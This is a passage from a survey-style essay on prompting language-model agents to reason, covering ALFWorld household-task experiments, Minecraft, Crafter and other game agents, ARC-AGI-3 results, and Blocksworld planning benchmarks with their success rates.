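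The team tested this in ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks. The agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1", and the game describes what is there. The tasks fall into six types: putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning, heating or cooling it, examining it under a lamp, and putting two objects somewhere. The agent can't see inside a closed cupboard or across the room, so it has to search. A room may have more than 50 places to look.

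In one published game the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent's run, with its thoughts shortened and a stretch of searching cut, went like this:

| Thought | Command | Reply from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Find and take a knife, clean it in the sink, then put it on a countertop | | |
| It could be in a cabinet, a drawer or on a countertop, among other places; start with cabinet 1 | go to cabinet 1 | A bowl |
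| | go to nine other places in turn | No knife in view |
| | go to countertop 2 | A knife and six other things |
| Found a knife, so take it | take knife 1 | Knife in hand |
| Now go to the sink and clean it | go to sinkbasin 1 | A fork, a lettuce, a spatula |
| | clean knife 1 | Knife clean |
| Now put it on countertop 1 | go to countertop 1, then put knife 1 there | Done |

The same model, prompted with the same examples but without the thoughts, found the knife sooner, in the second place it looked. It then tried to clean the knife at a countertop. The game returned "Nothing happens", as it does for any command with an unmet precondition. The agent never went to the sink and kept moving among the same few countertops, repeating commands that had already failed.

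The thoughts helped after the successful agent had found the knife, by keeping "go to the sink and clean it" in the text between picking the knife up and putting it down. They did not make the search more thorough. The agent walked past six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any, and found the knife because it was lying in the open.

Yao and colleagues used PaLM without any further training. For each type of task they wrote out three solved games and made six prompts, each with two of the games in a particular order. They tested on 134 new games and compared three versions of the prompt:

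| Agent | Best of six prompts | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only, no thoughts | 45% | not given |
| Thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue | 53% | 48% |
| ReAct | 71% | 57% |

BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of task, reached a 37% success rate. The worst of the six ReAct prompts reached 48%, which was still higher than the best prompt without thoughts.

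The middle row tests a prompt, not the Inner Monologue robot. The prompt limited the thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal. They left out when a subgoal was finished, what came next, and where a household object was likely to be. In the knife game, this version wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, picked up the dirty one, put it on the countertop and then kept trying to put it down again. All three versions received the same feedback from the game, so the gap between 53% and 71% comes from what the thoughts contained.

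The benefit of thoughts also depended on the choice of prompts. The reported figures for each task type appear to use whichever prompt worked best for that type. With prompts chosen this way, ReAct won 101 of the 134 games (75%) and the agent without thoughts won 85 (63%). This narrows the gap from 26 points to 12, which suggests that an unlucky choice of examples affected the agent without thoughts more.

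Without feedback, a model can invent facts as it reasons. The ReAct paper compared versions of the same model on factual questions, some that could search Wikipedia and others that could only reason. In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain-of-thought. In one common error, ReAct failed to respond sensibly to what it found and repeated the same thought and search until it ran out of turns.

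### Another attempt, or another plan

An agent that gets stuck in a loop may do better if it starts again with an explanation of why it failed. In *Reflexion* (2023), the language model writes a short note after a failed attempt about what went wrong, and the program adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. For the milk task, the note might read: "I tried to take the milk while still holding the cup. Next time, put the cup down at the table first." The model's weights stay the same, so only the notes carry over. *Reflexion* reports that the method beat strong baselines on ALFWorld by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of attempts.

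Written reflections take up space in the prompt, so they have to be limited. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) acts using ReAct and keeps at most three reflections, discarding the oldest when it adds a fourth.

To learn from a complete failure by trying again, an agent needs an environment that can be reset. A game resets easily, but a kitchen with milk on the floor has to be cleaned first. Most people would also lose patience with a robot that took twelve attempts at one household task. The result is therefore better evidence of what a physical robot could learn in simulation or from harmless failures than of how it would do on a first attempt.

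In *LLM-Planner* (2022), the agent makes one attempt but can change its plan partway through. The language model writes a high-level plan at the start, and a separate program carries it out. If the agent gets stuck, the model receives what the agent has perceived so far and writes a new plan. If the milk turned out to be on the counter, for instance, the new plan could leave out the fridge. Agents that play Minecraft replan in much the same way. This takes fewer model calls than ReAct, which calls the model before every command. However, the model gets feedback only about problems that stop the agent, and that feedback may come late.

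### Changing the thoughts and the examples

ReAct soon became a standard way to build agents, and a group at Arizona State University asked whether the thoughts were responsible for its scores. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results for a dozen rewrites of the ALFWorld examples. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the same work, adds more models and an agent that writes no thoughts.

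The team gathered all the thoughts of a solved game into one block at the start. They also tried replacing the thoughts with a placebo, a sentence about taking a deep breath and working step by step. They added failed commands to the examples, which had none in the original prompts. They also changed which solved games the model saw. In the strictest version, both games came from a different type of task than the one the model had to solve.

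| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| ReAct, thoughts between commands | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Failed commands in the examples | 43.3% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
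| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude Opus, Anthropic's 2024 model, were run on only 60 each to save money, so a score of 50% for either has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

For three of the four models, a single block of reasoning at the start worked better than thoughts spread through the game. Every agent in the table saw the game's reply after each command, so only the placement of the reasoning differed. One published run suggests how later thoughts can do harm. The ReAct agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil and went to an empty shelf, but reasoned that it needed a different one because that shelf was empty. At the next shelf it found a mug and reasoned that it needed an empty shelf. It never completed the task, while the agent that reasoned at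 the start did.

The main result, in the bottom row, is that every model's success rate fell below 7% when both examples came from another type of task. Replacing 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only three points. Given examples of putting one object somewhere, GPT-3.5-Instruct solved 52% of tasks of the same kind and 9% of those that asked for two objects. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the solved games in their prompt, and that the similarity between example and task explains most of the performance that others had credited to reasoning.

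The best evidence against this is in the same tables. Claude Opus gained 13 points from thoughts and lost 27 when a placebo replaced them, winning 18 of 60 games instead of 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5-Instruct also did worse with the placebo, by 10 points. The 2024 preprint had reported its ReAct score as 44.7%, close enough to the placebo's 41% to suggest that the content of the thoughts hardly mattered, but the published version raised that score to 50.7% and left the others unchanged. So the content mattered for two of the four models. For the other two, it mattered little, or the thoughts were worse than none.

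A second explanation for the collapse in the bottom row is that the game accepts only commands in a fixed form, which the model learns from the solved games. In the strictest version, an agent that had to clean something saw two games about cooling, and an agent that had to heat something saw two about putting things down, so neither saw the command it needed. An agent that had to put an object somewhere saw two games about examining things under a lamp, which don't involve putting anything down. Part of the drop may therefore come from missing instructions rather than a failure to generalise. Missing instructions probably don't explain all of it, because Claude Opus had extra instructions on how to write commands and still scored 6.6%. GPT-3.5-Instruct also failed every simple put-down task after seeing examples of heating, which include a put-down, though it had scored only 18% with matching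 examples.

GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld with every prompt, with or without thoughts, because it explained its choice before giving the command and the program accepted only the bare command. The team kept this rule to treat all models alike. That is fair between models, but a zero reflects the program's strict format requirement more than the model's planning.

There is also some direct evidence that a model's thoughts affect its commands. Yao and colleagues took a failing ALFWorld run, removed an invented sentence from one thought and added hints to another. When the model continued from there, it completed the task. The hints came from a person who knew what had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model could have produced them itself.

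The experiments support a narrower claim than either side made in its abstract. Writing thoughts between commands can help a model keep track of a subgoal from one step to the next, and it improved the results of PaLM and Claude Opus. It does not help every model, since GPT-4 won 42 of 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them. No way of writing the thoughts made up for examples that did not fit the task. A decisive test would give every model a list of the commands, accept any readable answer, and vary only the thoughts. This would be hard to do with the newest models, which reason before every command whether or not the prompt asks for it.

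### Preconditions that the game never explains

An agent that receives the reply "Nothing happens" can tell that its command failed, but not why. It could be in the wrong place, have its hand full or be facing a closed door. *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes how this turns into a cycle. The agent misses a precondition, receives an uninformative reply and draws a wrong conclusion about the state, which makes its next command more likely to fail too. The loop in the knife game follows this pattern.

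RPMS lets the language model choose the commands and adds three components. The first is a record of the state, which holds the agent's location, what is in its hand, which containers are open, and where it last saw each object. An ordinary program updates the record by matching patterns in the game's replies, without calling the model. For the milk task, the record would show that the hand holds a cup and the fridge is closed, the two facts the careless plan overlooked.

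A manual of rules written by people comes next, and the program adds it to the prompt at every step. Some rules are general, such as finishing with one object before picking up another. Others describe oddities of the game. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent standing at the microwave with an object in hand heats it with a single command, and the object stays in the agent's hand afterwards. A model that relies on common sense is likely to get this wrong.

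The last addition is a memory of 233 entries from earlier practice games: 157 lessons from failures, 64 command sequences that worked, and 12 checked descriptions of what a command needs and does. The program drops entries that don't suit the current state, such as advice recorded with an empty hand when the hand is full. Rules override any entries that contradict them.

The team ran the 134 ALFWorld games with each part switched on or off. The model, Meta's small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, had one attempt at each game. The baseline was a ReAct agent that shared the rest of the prompt.

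| Llama 3.1 8B | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| With rules | 50.7% | 59.7% |

Rules alone added 15 points and memory alone added five, but the effect of memory varied widely by task. It raised success on the simplest put-down tasks from 33% to 71% and lowered it on the lamp tasks from 56% to 11%, or from ten games won to two. Advice from a different situation can hurt performance. Combining rules and memory without resolving conflicts between them gave 47.8%, slightly worse than rules alone. Even the full system did worse than rules alone on cooling tasks, 48% against 62%, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to old failure lessons that clashed with the game's rules.

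The rules also changed how the agent failed. Without them, every failed game ran to the limit of 50 commands, but with them most failed games ended early because the agent had committed to a wrong action. That saves time in a game, but a real robot that quickly does the wrong thing may be more dangerous than one that wanders about.

The full system's gain over the ReAct baseline shrank from 24 points for the smallest model to 12 for the strongest. It raised the score from 72.4% to 88.1% with Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version, and from 86.6% to 98.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still went from 18 lost games to two, so its losses without the system came largely from information missing from the prompt. More than a year of progress in models had not removed those losses.

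The experiment doesn't separate knowledge of how a household works from knowledge of how ALFWorld works. The rule about the microwave would be wrong in a real kitchen, where the food has to go inside. The team also tested the system in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments, where it raised GPT-4's average score from 44.9 to 54.0 out of 100. The general rules carried over, but the team had to rewrite the rest of the manual, as someone would for each new robot and each new kitchen.

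## Reasoning prompts for game-playing agents, 2023–2026

People wrote the rules that helped the ALFWorld agent. Other computer games are a convenient way to test how far a model can get without such help. In a survival game like Minecraft, each tool depends on an earlier one. To mine a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which needs smelted iron, which needs a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and so on back to collecting wood. Researchers can restart the game as often as they like and generate a new map each time, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one. The game also records what the player has obtained, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks right.

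### A manual taken from a research paper

Crafter is a simplified Minecraft seen from above. The player has 17 actions and can unlock 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. In *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, compiled a manual from the academic paper that introduced the game. GPT-4 then played using this manual, without any training or example games.

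To make the manual, a program splits the paper's source text into paragraphs and asks the model whether each one would help a player and whether it describes how the game works. It keeps every paragraph that gets at least one yes. For each one, the model lists the helpful information, the objects to use or avoid, and the objectives and actions with their requirements. The model then merges the lists and removes duplicates.

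During play, ordinary image-matching software turns the screen into sentences that give the nearest object of each kind, its distance and its direction. GPT-4 then answers nine questions before every action:

1. Which objects are in view, and what does each provide and require?
2. What was the last action?
3. Does the player meet the requirements for each object?
4. Did the last action succeed, and if not, why?
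5. What are the top three subtasks?
6. What does the top subtask require, and what should the player do first?
7. What are the five best actions, and what does each require?
8. Does the player meet those requirements?
9. Which executable action is best?

The questions form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to their start. An arrow from question u to question v means that v needs the answer to u. The program asks the questions in an order that respects the arrows. For question v at turn t, the model receives

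(manual, dₜ₋₁, dₜ, answers to every u with an arrow to v)

where dₜ is the description of the screen. It doesn't see the other answers. Question 8, for instance, depends on question 7 and is a check of preconditions. The program searches the last answer for the name of one of the 17 actions and carries it out. If it finds none, it uses "Do", the general command for interacting with whatever is in front of the player.

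| Player | Score | Reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | – |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% | 12.3 | 0 |
| DreamerV3, the best reinforcement learning agent | 14.5% | 11.7 | 1 million |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 | 0 |

SPRING nearly doubled DreamerV3's score but gained only 5% in reward, which is within the margin of error. The reward is roughly the number of achievements unlocked in a game. The score combines the success rates s₁ to s₂₂ on the separate achievements, in percent:

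S = exp( (1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

The score favours an agent that sometimes reaches the difficult achievements. An agent that unlocks all 22 achievements half the time scores 50%, while one that always unlocks the same 11 and never the others scores √101 − 1, or about 9%, although both average 11 per game. SPRING made stone pickaxes and collected iron more than ten times as often as the trained agents, which had to discover these chains of steps by trial. But it never placed a stone on the ground, one of the easiest achievements, because the paper didn't describe this as useful.

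Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Each figure comes from five trials.

| What GPT-4 received | Reward |
|---|---|
| Manual and nine linked questions | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| Manual and "Let's think step by step" | 7.3 ± 4.4 |
| Manual and the nine questions as a plain list | 4.3 ± 3.9 |
| Manual and the last question only | 2.4 ± 1.3 |
| Nine linked questions, no manual | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the manual but no reasoning, GPT-4 did about as well as random actions. Adding "Let's think step by step" tripled its reward, but the results varied widely from trial to trial. Asking all nine questions in a list did not help reliably either. The model might answer early in the list that it needed a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone ahead, then fail to use that answer when choosing an action. The graph shortened each prompt by including only the relevant answers.

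In the last row, removing the manual also removed the list of actions, so GPT-4 may have been guessing at their names. The result therefore may not show that reasoning is useless without knowledge of the game. Wu and colleagues regarded Crafter as new to GPT-4, but *Mars* (2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game, probably because so much of the game resembles Minecraft. A shorter manual, with only the actions and their requirements, was enough for a reward of 8.2. Much of the full manual's value may therefore have come from the exact commands and their requirements.

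Even the full manual omitted how much wood a crafting table takes and how much stone a furnace takes, as *SmartPlay* (2023) notes. Wu and colleagues also deleted the rule that a wooden pickaxe requires a nearby table. The agent failed to make the pickaxe, tried other things and eventually worked out the missing requirement, but the delay lowered its reward to 9.4.

The nine questions did not transfer well to other models. GPT-3.5 earned a reward of 3.3 with them. According to *AgentKit* (2024), SPRING also did worse with GPT-4-turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4. That model followed instructions more consistently, so it may have got stuck more easily. The *AgentKit* agent, which added reflection and learning during play, earned 80% more reward than SPRING with the same model. SPRING made nine queries per action, so a long game could cost up to $270 at 2023 prices.

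### Explaining a failed plan

SPRING chose every single movement, which is impractical in Minecraft, where an agent may need thousands of mouse and keyboard actions for one item. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, split the work between a language model and a controller, a neural network that had learned by imitation to carry out short goals such as mining a log. Their system, DEPS, works in a loop:

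1. The language model writes a plan as a Python-like program that states the materials and tool for each goal.
2. A selector picks the next goal from those that are currently possible.
3. The controller attempts it.
4. If it fails, a descriptor turns the game's data, such as the inventory and the terrain, into text.
5. The language model explains the failure, for example that the goal needs an iron pickaxe which the plan never made.
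6. The language model rewrites the plan, and the loop returns to step 2.

The selector is a second neural network, trained on recorded play to estimate μ(g, s), the number of time steps needed to reach goal g from state s. It chooses goal g with probability

f(g) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))

where the sum covers all the candidate goals g′. A player who needs meat can kill a sheep, a cow or a pig, and the selector favours whichever the agent can reach soonest.

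Every planner used the same controller and had an example in its prompt, so "zero-shot" here means that the planner had no training on the tasks. The planners attempted each of 71 tasks 30 times, starting with an empty inventory.

| Planner | Average success |
|---|---|
| Plan written once, as in Huang and colleagues' work | 15.4% |
| ProgPrompt | 16.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 18.9% |
| Inner Monologue | 21.6% |
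| Code as Policies | 25.8% |
| DEPS without the selector | 39.4% |
| DEPS | 48.6% |

Chain-of-thought prompting added only 3.5 points over a plan written once, while the full DEPS loop added 33. Part of the difference may come from the language models, since DEPS and the two program-writing methods used Codex and the other three used a version of GPT-3.5. The explanations and new plans in DEPS added about 14 points over Code as Policies, which also used Codex, and the selector added another nine. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version that described the failure without explaining it, so the explanation's separate contribution is unknown.

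DEPS succeeded more often when it could revise its plan. Its success rate rose from 29% to 80% on basic tasks such as making a wooden door, and from 0.6% to 12.6% on iron tools. Most of the gain on iron tools came after the fifth revision.

DEPS obtained a diamond in 0.59% of its attempts. Obtaining a diamond requires completing at least 13 goals in the right order, so if each were equally difficult, the success rate per goal would be about 67%. To separate planning from control, DEPS also tested its planner in a text version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no movement. There the success rate was 50% for diamonds and 70% for iron tools, compared with 12.6% for iron tools in the regular game. Most of the failures on these tasks therefore came from carrying out the plan, although planning was also unreliable.

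### Skills stored as code

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) avoided the controller problem by having GPT-4 write programs for an existing Minecraft programming interface, which handles movement and provides the exact state of the game. The agent's only fixed goal is to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 is given the agent's inventory, surroundings and past results, proposes a task that should be within reach, and reasons in steps before writing a program for it.

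If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the error and tries again. In one example it wrote a function for crafting a stone shovel, and the game returned a message that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks. The revised program checked the number of planks first and collected wood if there were too few, so the precondition learned from the failure applied every time the program ran.

Because a program can run without errors and still fail its task, Voyager gives the task and the agent's current state to another instance of GPT-4, which judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to do. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. Voyager stores successful programs in a skill library, indexed by an embedding of a short description. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant skills, and new programs can call old ones.

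In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents the team compared it with. It made wooden tools after an average of six rounds, while AutoGPT, a popular agent program that divides a goal into subgoals, needed 92 rounds. ReAct and Reflexion never made any, but the vague goal of exploring suited them badly because neither has a way to propose suitable tasks.

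The team changed six parts of the system in turn:

- Replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order cut the number of items found by 93%.
- Removing the check of whether a task was complete cut it by 73%, the largest loss from any kind of feedback.
- With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.
- Without the skill library, progress levelled off later in the run.

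The team also put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager completed all 12 runs with its skill library and still completed 11 without it, though without it the agent typically needed about 50% more rounds. AutoGPT completed no runs on its own and four with Voyager's library.

None of the six changes removed the instruction to reason before writing code, so the experiment can't show what the reasoning text contributed. Results fell steeply when the task order was random, which suggests that GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft mattered a lot, since the model has to know roughly which items come first. That knowledge was sometimes wrong, as when GPT-4 proposed making a copper sword, which the game didn't have, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The checker also made mistakes, such as not accepting spider string as evidence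 that the agent had killed a spider.

### Knowing a rule and breaking it

The Minecraft and Crafter agents each had a harness built for one game. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) instead tested models on six games with one simple harness. The games ranged from BabyAI, where an agent walks around a grid to fetch coloured objects, to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The prompt contained the rules and the list of commands but no worked examples, and the model had to reply with its next action.

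Scores run from 0 to 100. The NetHack score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the player reaches, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall average, 32.6%. GPT-4o scored 78% on BabyAI and 33% on Crafter. The best NetHack score was 1.6%, from OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. That was nearly three times the next model's score, but the team could afford to test o1-preview only on NetHack. Adding pictures to the text descriptions lowered GPT-4o's average from 32.3% to 22.6% but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's slightly.

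Paglieri and colleagues report that models playing NetHack failed to act on what they knew about the game. The models often left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game, and died from eating rotten food. When asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the same models correctly answered that leaving is fatal and that rotten food can kill. Models also died from overeating even when the prompt advised against it.

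However, the separate question partly helps the model by naming the dangerous action and asking about its consequences. During play, the model has to think of asking this itself. SPRING's list of questions forced the model to do so at every turn. BALROG's standard prompt asked only for the next action, which gave most models no room to recall what they knew. Running the same games with a question such as "What could go wrong if you do this?" before each action would have been informative, but Paglieri and colleagues left reasoning prompts to future work.

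The harness may also explain some of the poor exploration. In one text game, the agent had to find a coin in a house of 40 rooms. Agents kept returning to rooms they had already searched, and GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. The harness showed the model only the last 16 observations, so even an agent on the shortest route, which took 20 steps, could no longer see its observations of the first rooms by the time it reached the coin.

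Newer models do much better on at least one of BALROG's six games, Baba Is You, a puzzle in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The best 2024 model solved 44% of BALROG's puzzles based on it. *Baba is Agent*, a small personal test by meffmadd in 2026, gave eight levels to models running in a coding harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 seven and Claude Opus 4.7 five. The levels and the harness differ from BALROG's, so the results aren't directly comparable.

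### Famous games played to the end

In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the 1990s role-playing game Pokémon Blue. According to Google's technical report on the model, an independent engineer, Joel Zhang, built the harness it used to play. The harness read information from the game's memory, mapped the places the agent had seen, and let the model call separate instances of itself to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. The first run took about 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness. A second run with the finished harness took about 406 hours.

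Gemini's knowledge of the game both helped and misled it. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine, but in a later remake the guard wants tea. Gemini repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea, which doesn't exist in the original, and spent many hours looking for it.

In Portal, a 2007 puzzle game, the player moves through three-dimensional rooms by placing linked doorways on the walls. In September 2026 an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play it from start to finish. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that the game paused whenever the model was thinking and resumed only to carry out its next sequence of moves. InternetUA's *Результат за добу. ШІ-модель GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI пройшла гру Portal* (2026) adds that the harness supplied screenshots and the character's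 position.

The run took 3,336 tool calls and nearly 24 hours. The video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut out, so the game was paused for roughly eleven-twelfths of the run and advanced about two seconds per call on average. The model could therefore check the result of one jump before planning the next. A robot can sometimes stop to think too, but not when it must react immediately, such as when a cup it is carrying falls.

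The technology site KOCPC reports a total of about 434.8 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Of these, 426.4 million were cached input, text the model had processed in an earlier call. Each call averaged about 130,000 tokens, nearly all of them repeated, which suggests that the model could see a long record of its earlier moves throughout the run. The run would have cost $571.18 at standard prices, but CozyBlaze's subscription covered it.

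CozyBlaze supplied no walkthrough, but walkthroughs of Portal have been on the web for nearly two decades, and the model may have learned some of the solutions in training. It still had to work out its movements from what it saw, because a written solution doesn't provide them. CozyBlaze doesn't regard the run as a proper benchmark, and a single success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

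### Unfamiliar games and the memory of earlier turns

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are abstract, turn-based puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a semi-private set of these games, where prior knowledge of a particular game should help far less than it does in Minecraft or Portal.

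ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the model with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model writes notes and carries forward only what it chooses to keep. The second harness uses OpenAI's features for long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the earlier part of a conversation when it grows too long (compaction). The rows show how much reasoning the testers requested from the model.

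| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the model had only its notes, it generally did better the more it reasoned, but with the second harness the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. A model that loses its earlier thoughts has to work out the rules again from its notes at each turn, which takes more reasoning and allows more mistakes. On games it solved under both conditions, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the second harness.

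The preserved reasoning may not account for the whole gain, because the second harness also retained more of the conversation. In the last row, if a setting of "none" leaves little reasoning to preserve, the gain of 61.5 points must have come mostly from other parts of the record, such as what the game did after each move. However, the UK AI Security Institute's manual describes Astra as always reasoning, so the setting may not turn reasoning off completely. Testing a harness that kept the full record of moves and results but discarded the hidden reasoning would show how much of the gain came from each.

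The notes were often good. In one game Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time, its position, what it was carrying and its direction. The program in RPMS tracked much the same facts for the ALFWorld agent, but Astra chose them and invented the notation itself. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra made its own place to store skills and its own step for checking results, both of which Voyager's designers had built for their agent.

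Even good notes leave things out, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each compaction can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, the name of OpenAI's coding agent by 2026, the model can therefore keep notes and also search earlier parts of the conversation. A household agent might similarly search its history and learn that it had already tried a drawer and found it locked.

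Better models matter, as does better memory. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. By late November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The table doesn't list the harness used for each score, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models alone.

Astra also needed little trial and error. With the second harness and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public for the comparison. A robot would need this sort of efficiency, but the games are deterministic: the same action in the same state always has the same result. Once Astra had worked out a rule, it could rely on it for the rest of the game, whereas a gripper that picked up a wet glass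 once may drop it the next time.

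## Tests of prompted models on formal planning problems, 2022–2026

The prompt for a formal planning problem lists every fact about the starting position, every action with its preconditions and effects, and the goal, whereas the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to work out the rules. Nothing happens by chance, so neither an accident nor a missing instruction can explain a failed plan.

### Blocks on a table

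The best-known formal planning problem is Blocksworld, in which one hand uses four actions to move blocks, one at a time, between a table and stacks.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, nothing on X, hand empty | Hand holds X |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X on table, hand empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, nothing on X, hand empty | Hand holds X, nothing on Y |
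| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X, nothing on Y | X on Y, hand empty |

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) reports GPT-4's plan for a problem in which a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan was valid but had six steps because it also took the red block off the blue one.

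A short program can check such a plan exactly. It tracks the state step by step, as in the milk example, rejects the plan at the first unmet precondition, and compares the final state with the goal. Researchers write the problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and usually check plans with a program called VAL. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) shared Huang and colleagues' worry that human judges accept household plans too easily.

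A model might still solve Blocksworld from memory, since textbooks and competitions have used it for decades. Mystery Blocksworld makes that harder by renaming the actions and facts. Picking up a block becomes "attack", which is allowed only when "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true. Another version uses random strings as names. The logic doesn't change, so translating the names turns any valid plan for one version into a valid plan for the others. All the versions are equally hard for a classical planner, a program that searches systematically through the possible states and treats the names only as labels.

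### The first scores

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. The table shows how many of the 600 each model solved in Valmeekam and colleagues' 2023 study.

| Model and prompt | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one solved example | 6 | 0 |
| InstructGPT, one solved example | 41 | 14 |
| GPT-4, no example | 210 | 1 |
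| GPT-4, one solved example | 206 | 26 |
| GPT-4, one example with reasoning | 214 | 54 |

In the last row, the example gave the state before each action, the reason the action's preconditions held, and the state after it, as the good chain of thought did for the cup of milk. The prompt told GPT-4 to do the same. With this prompt, GPT-4 solved eight more of the 600 Blocksworld problems. Its score on Mystery Blocksworld doubled, a difference too large to be due to chance, but it still failed on 91% of the problems.

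Another PlanBench task suggests why the reasoning helped so little. GPT-4 received a state and a list of actions and had to write down the resulting state. It got 191 of 600 right. A model that makes such mistakes will write them into its reasoning, and every later step starts from a false state.

Even after fine-tuning on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions, GPT-3 solved only 122 of the 600 problems.

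### How specific a worked example has to be

A person who has seen a tower of three blocks built can build one of ten. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether reasoning examples teach a model in the same way. They wrote prompts at five levels, from general to specific:

1. *Any question.* "Let's think step by step", with no examples.
2. *Any planning problem.* Examples that track the state, as in the 2023 study.
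3. *Any Blocksworld problem.* Examples of a procedure that puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up.
4. *Table to stack.* Examples in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
5. *Alphabetical stacks.* The same, except that the stack always runs A, B, C and so on.

One study tested each prompt on the class of problems it was meant for. Reasoning improved results meaningfully only on the narrowest classes. The other study tested the prompts on the same 261 table-to-stack problems, with goal stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. These problems are very easy, because the plan is to find the bottom block and then pick up and stack each of the others. For a stack of n blocks, this takes 2(n − 1) actions, or 38 for 20 blocks.

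| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
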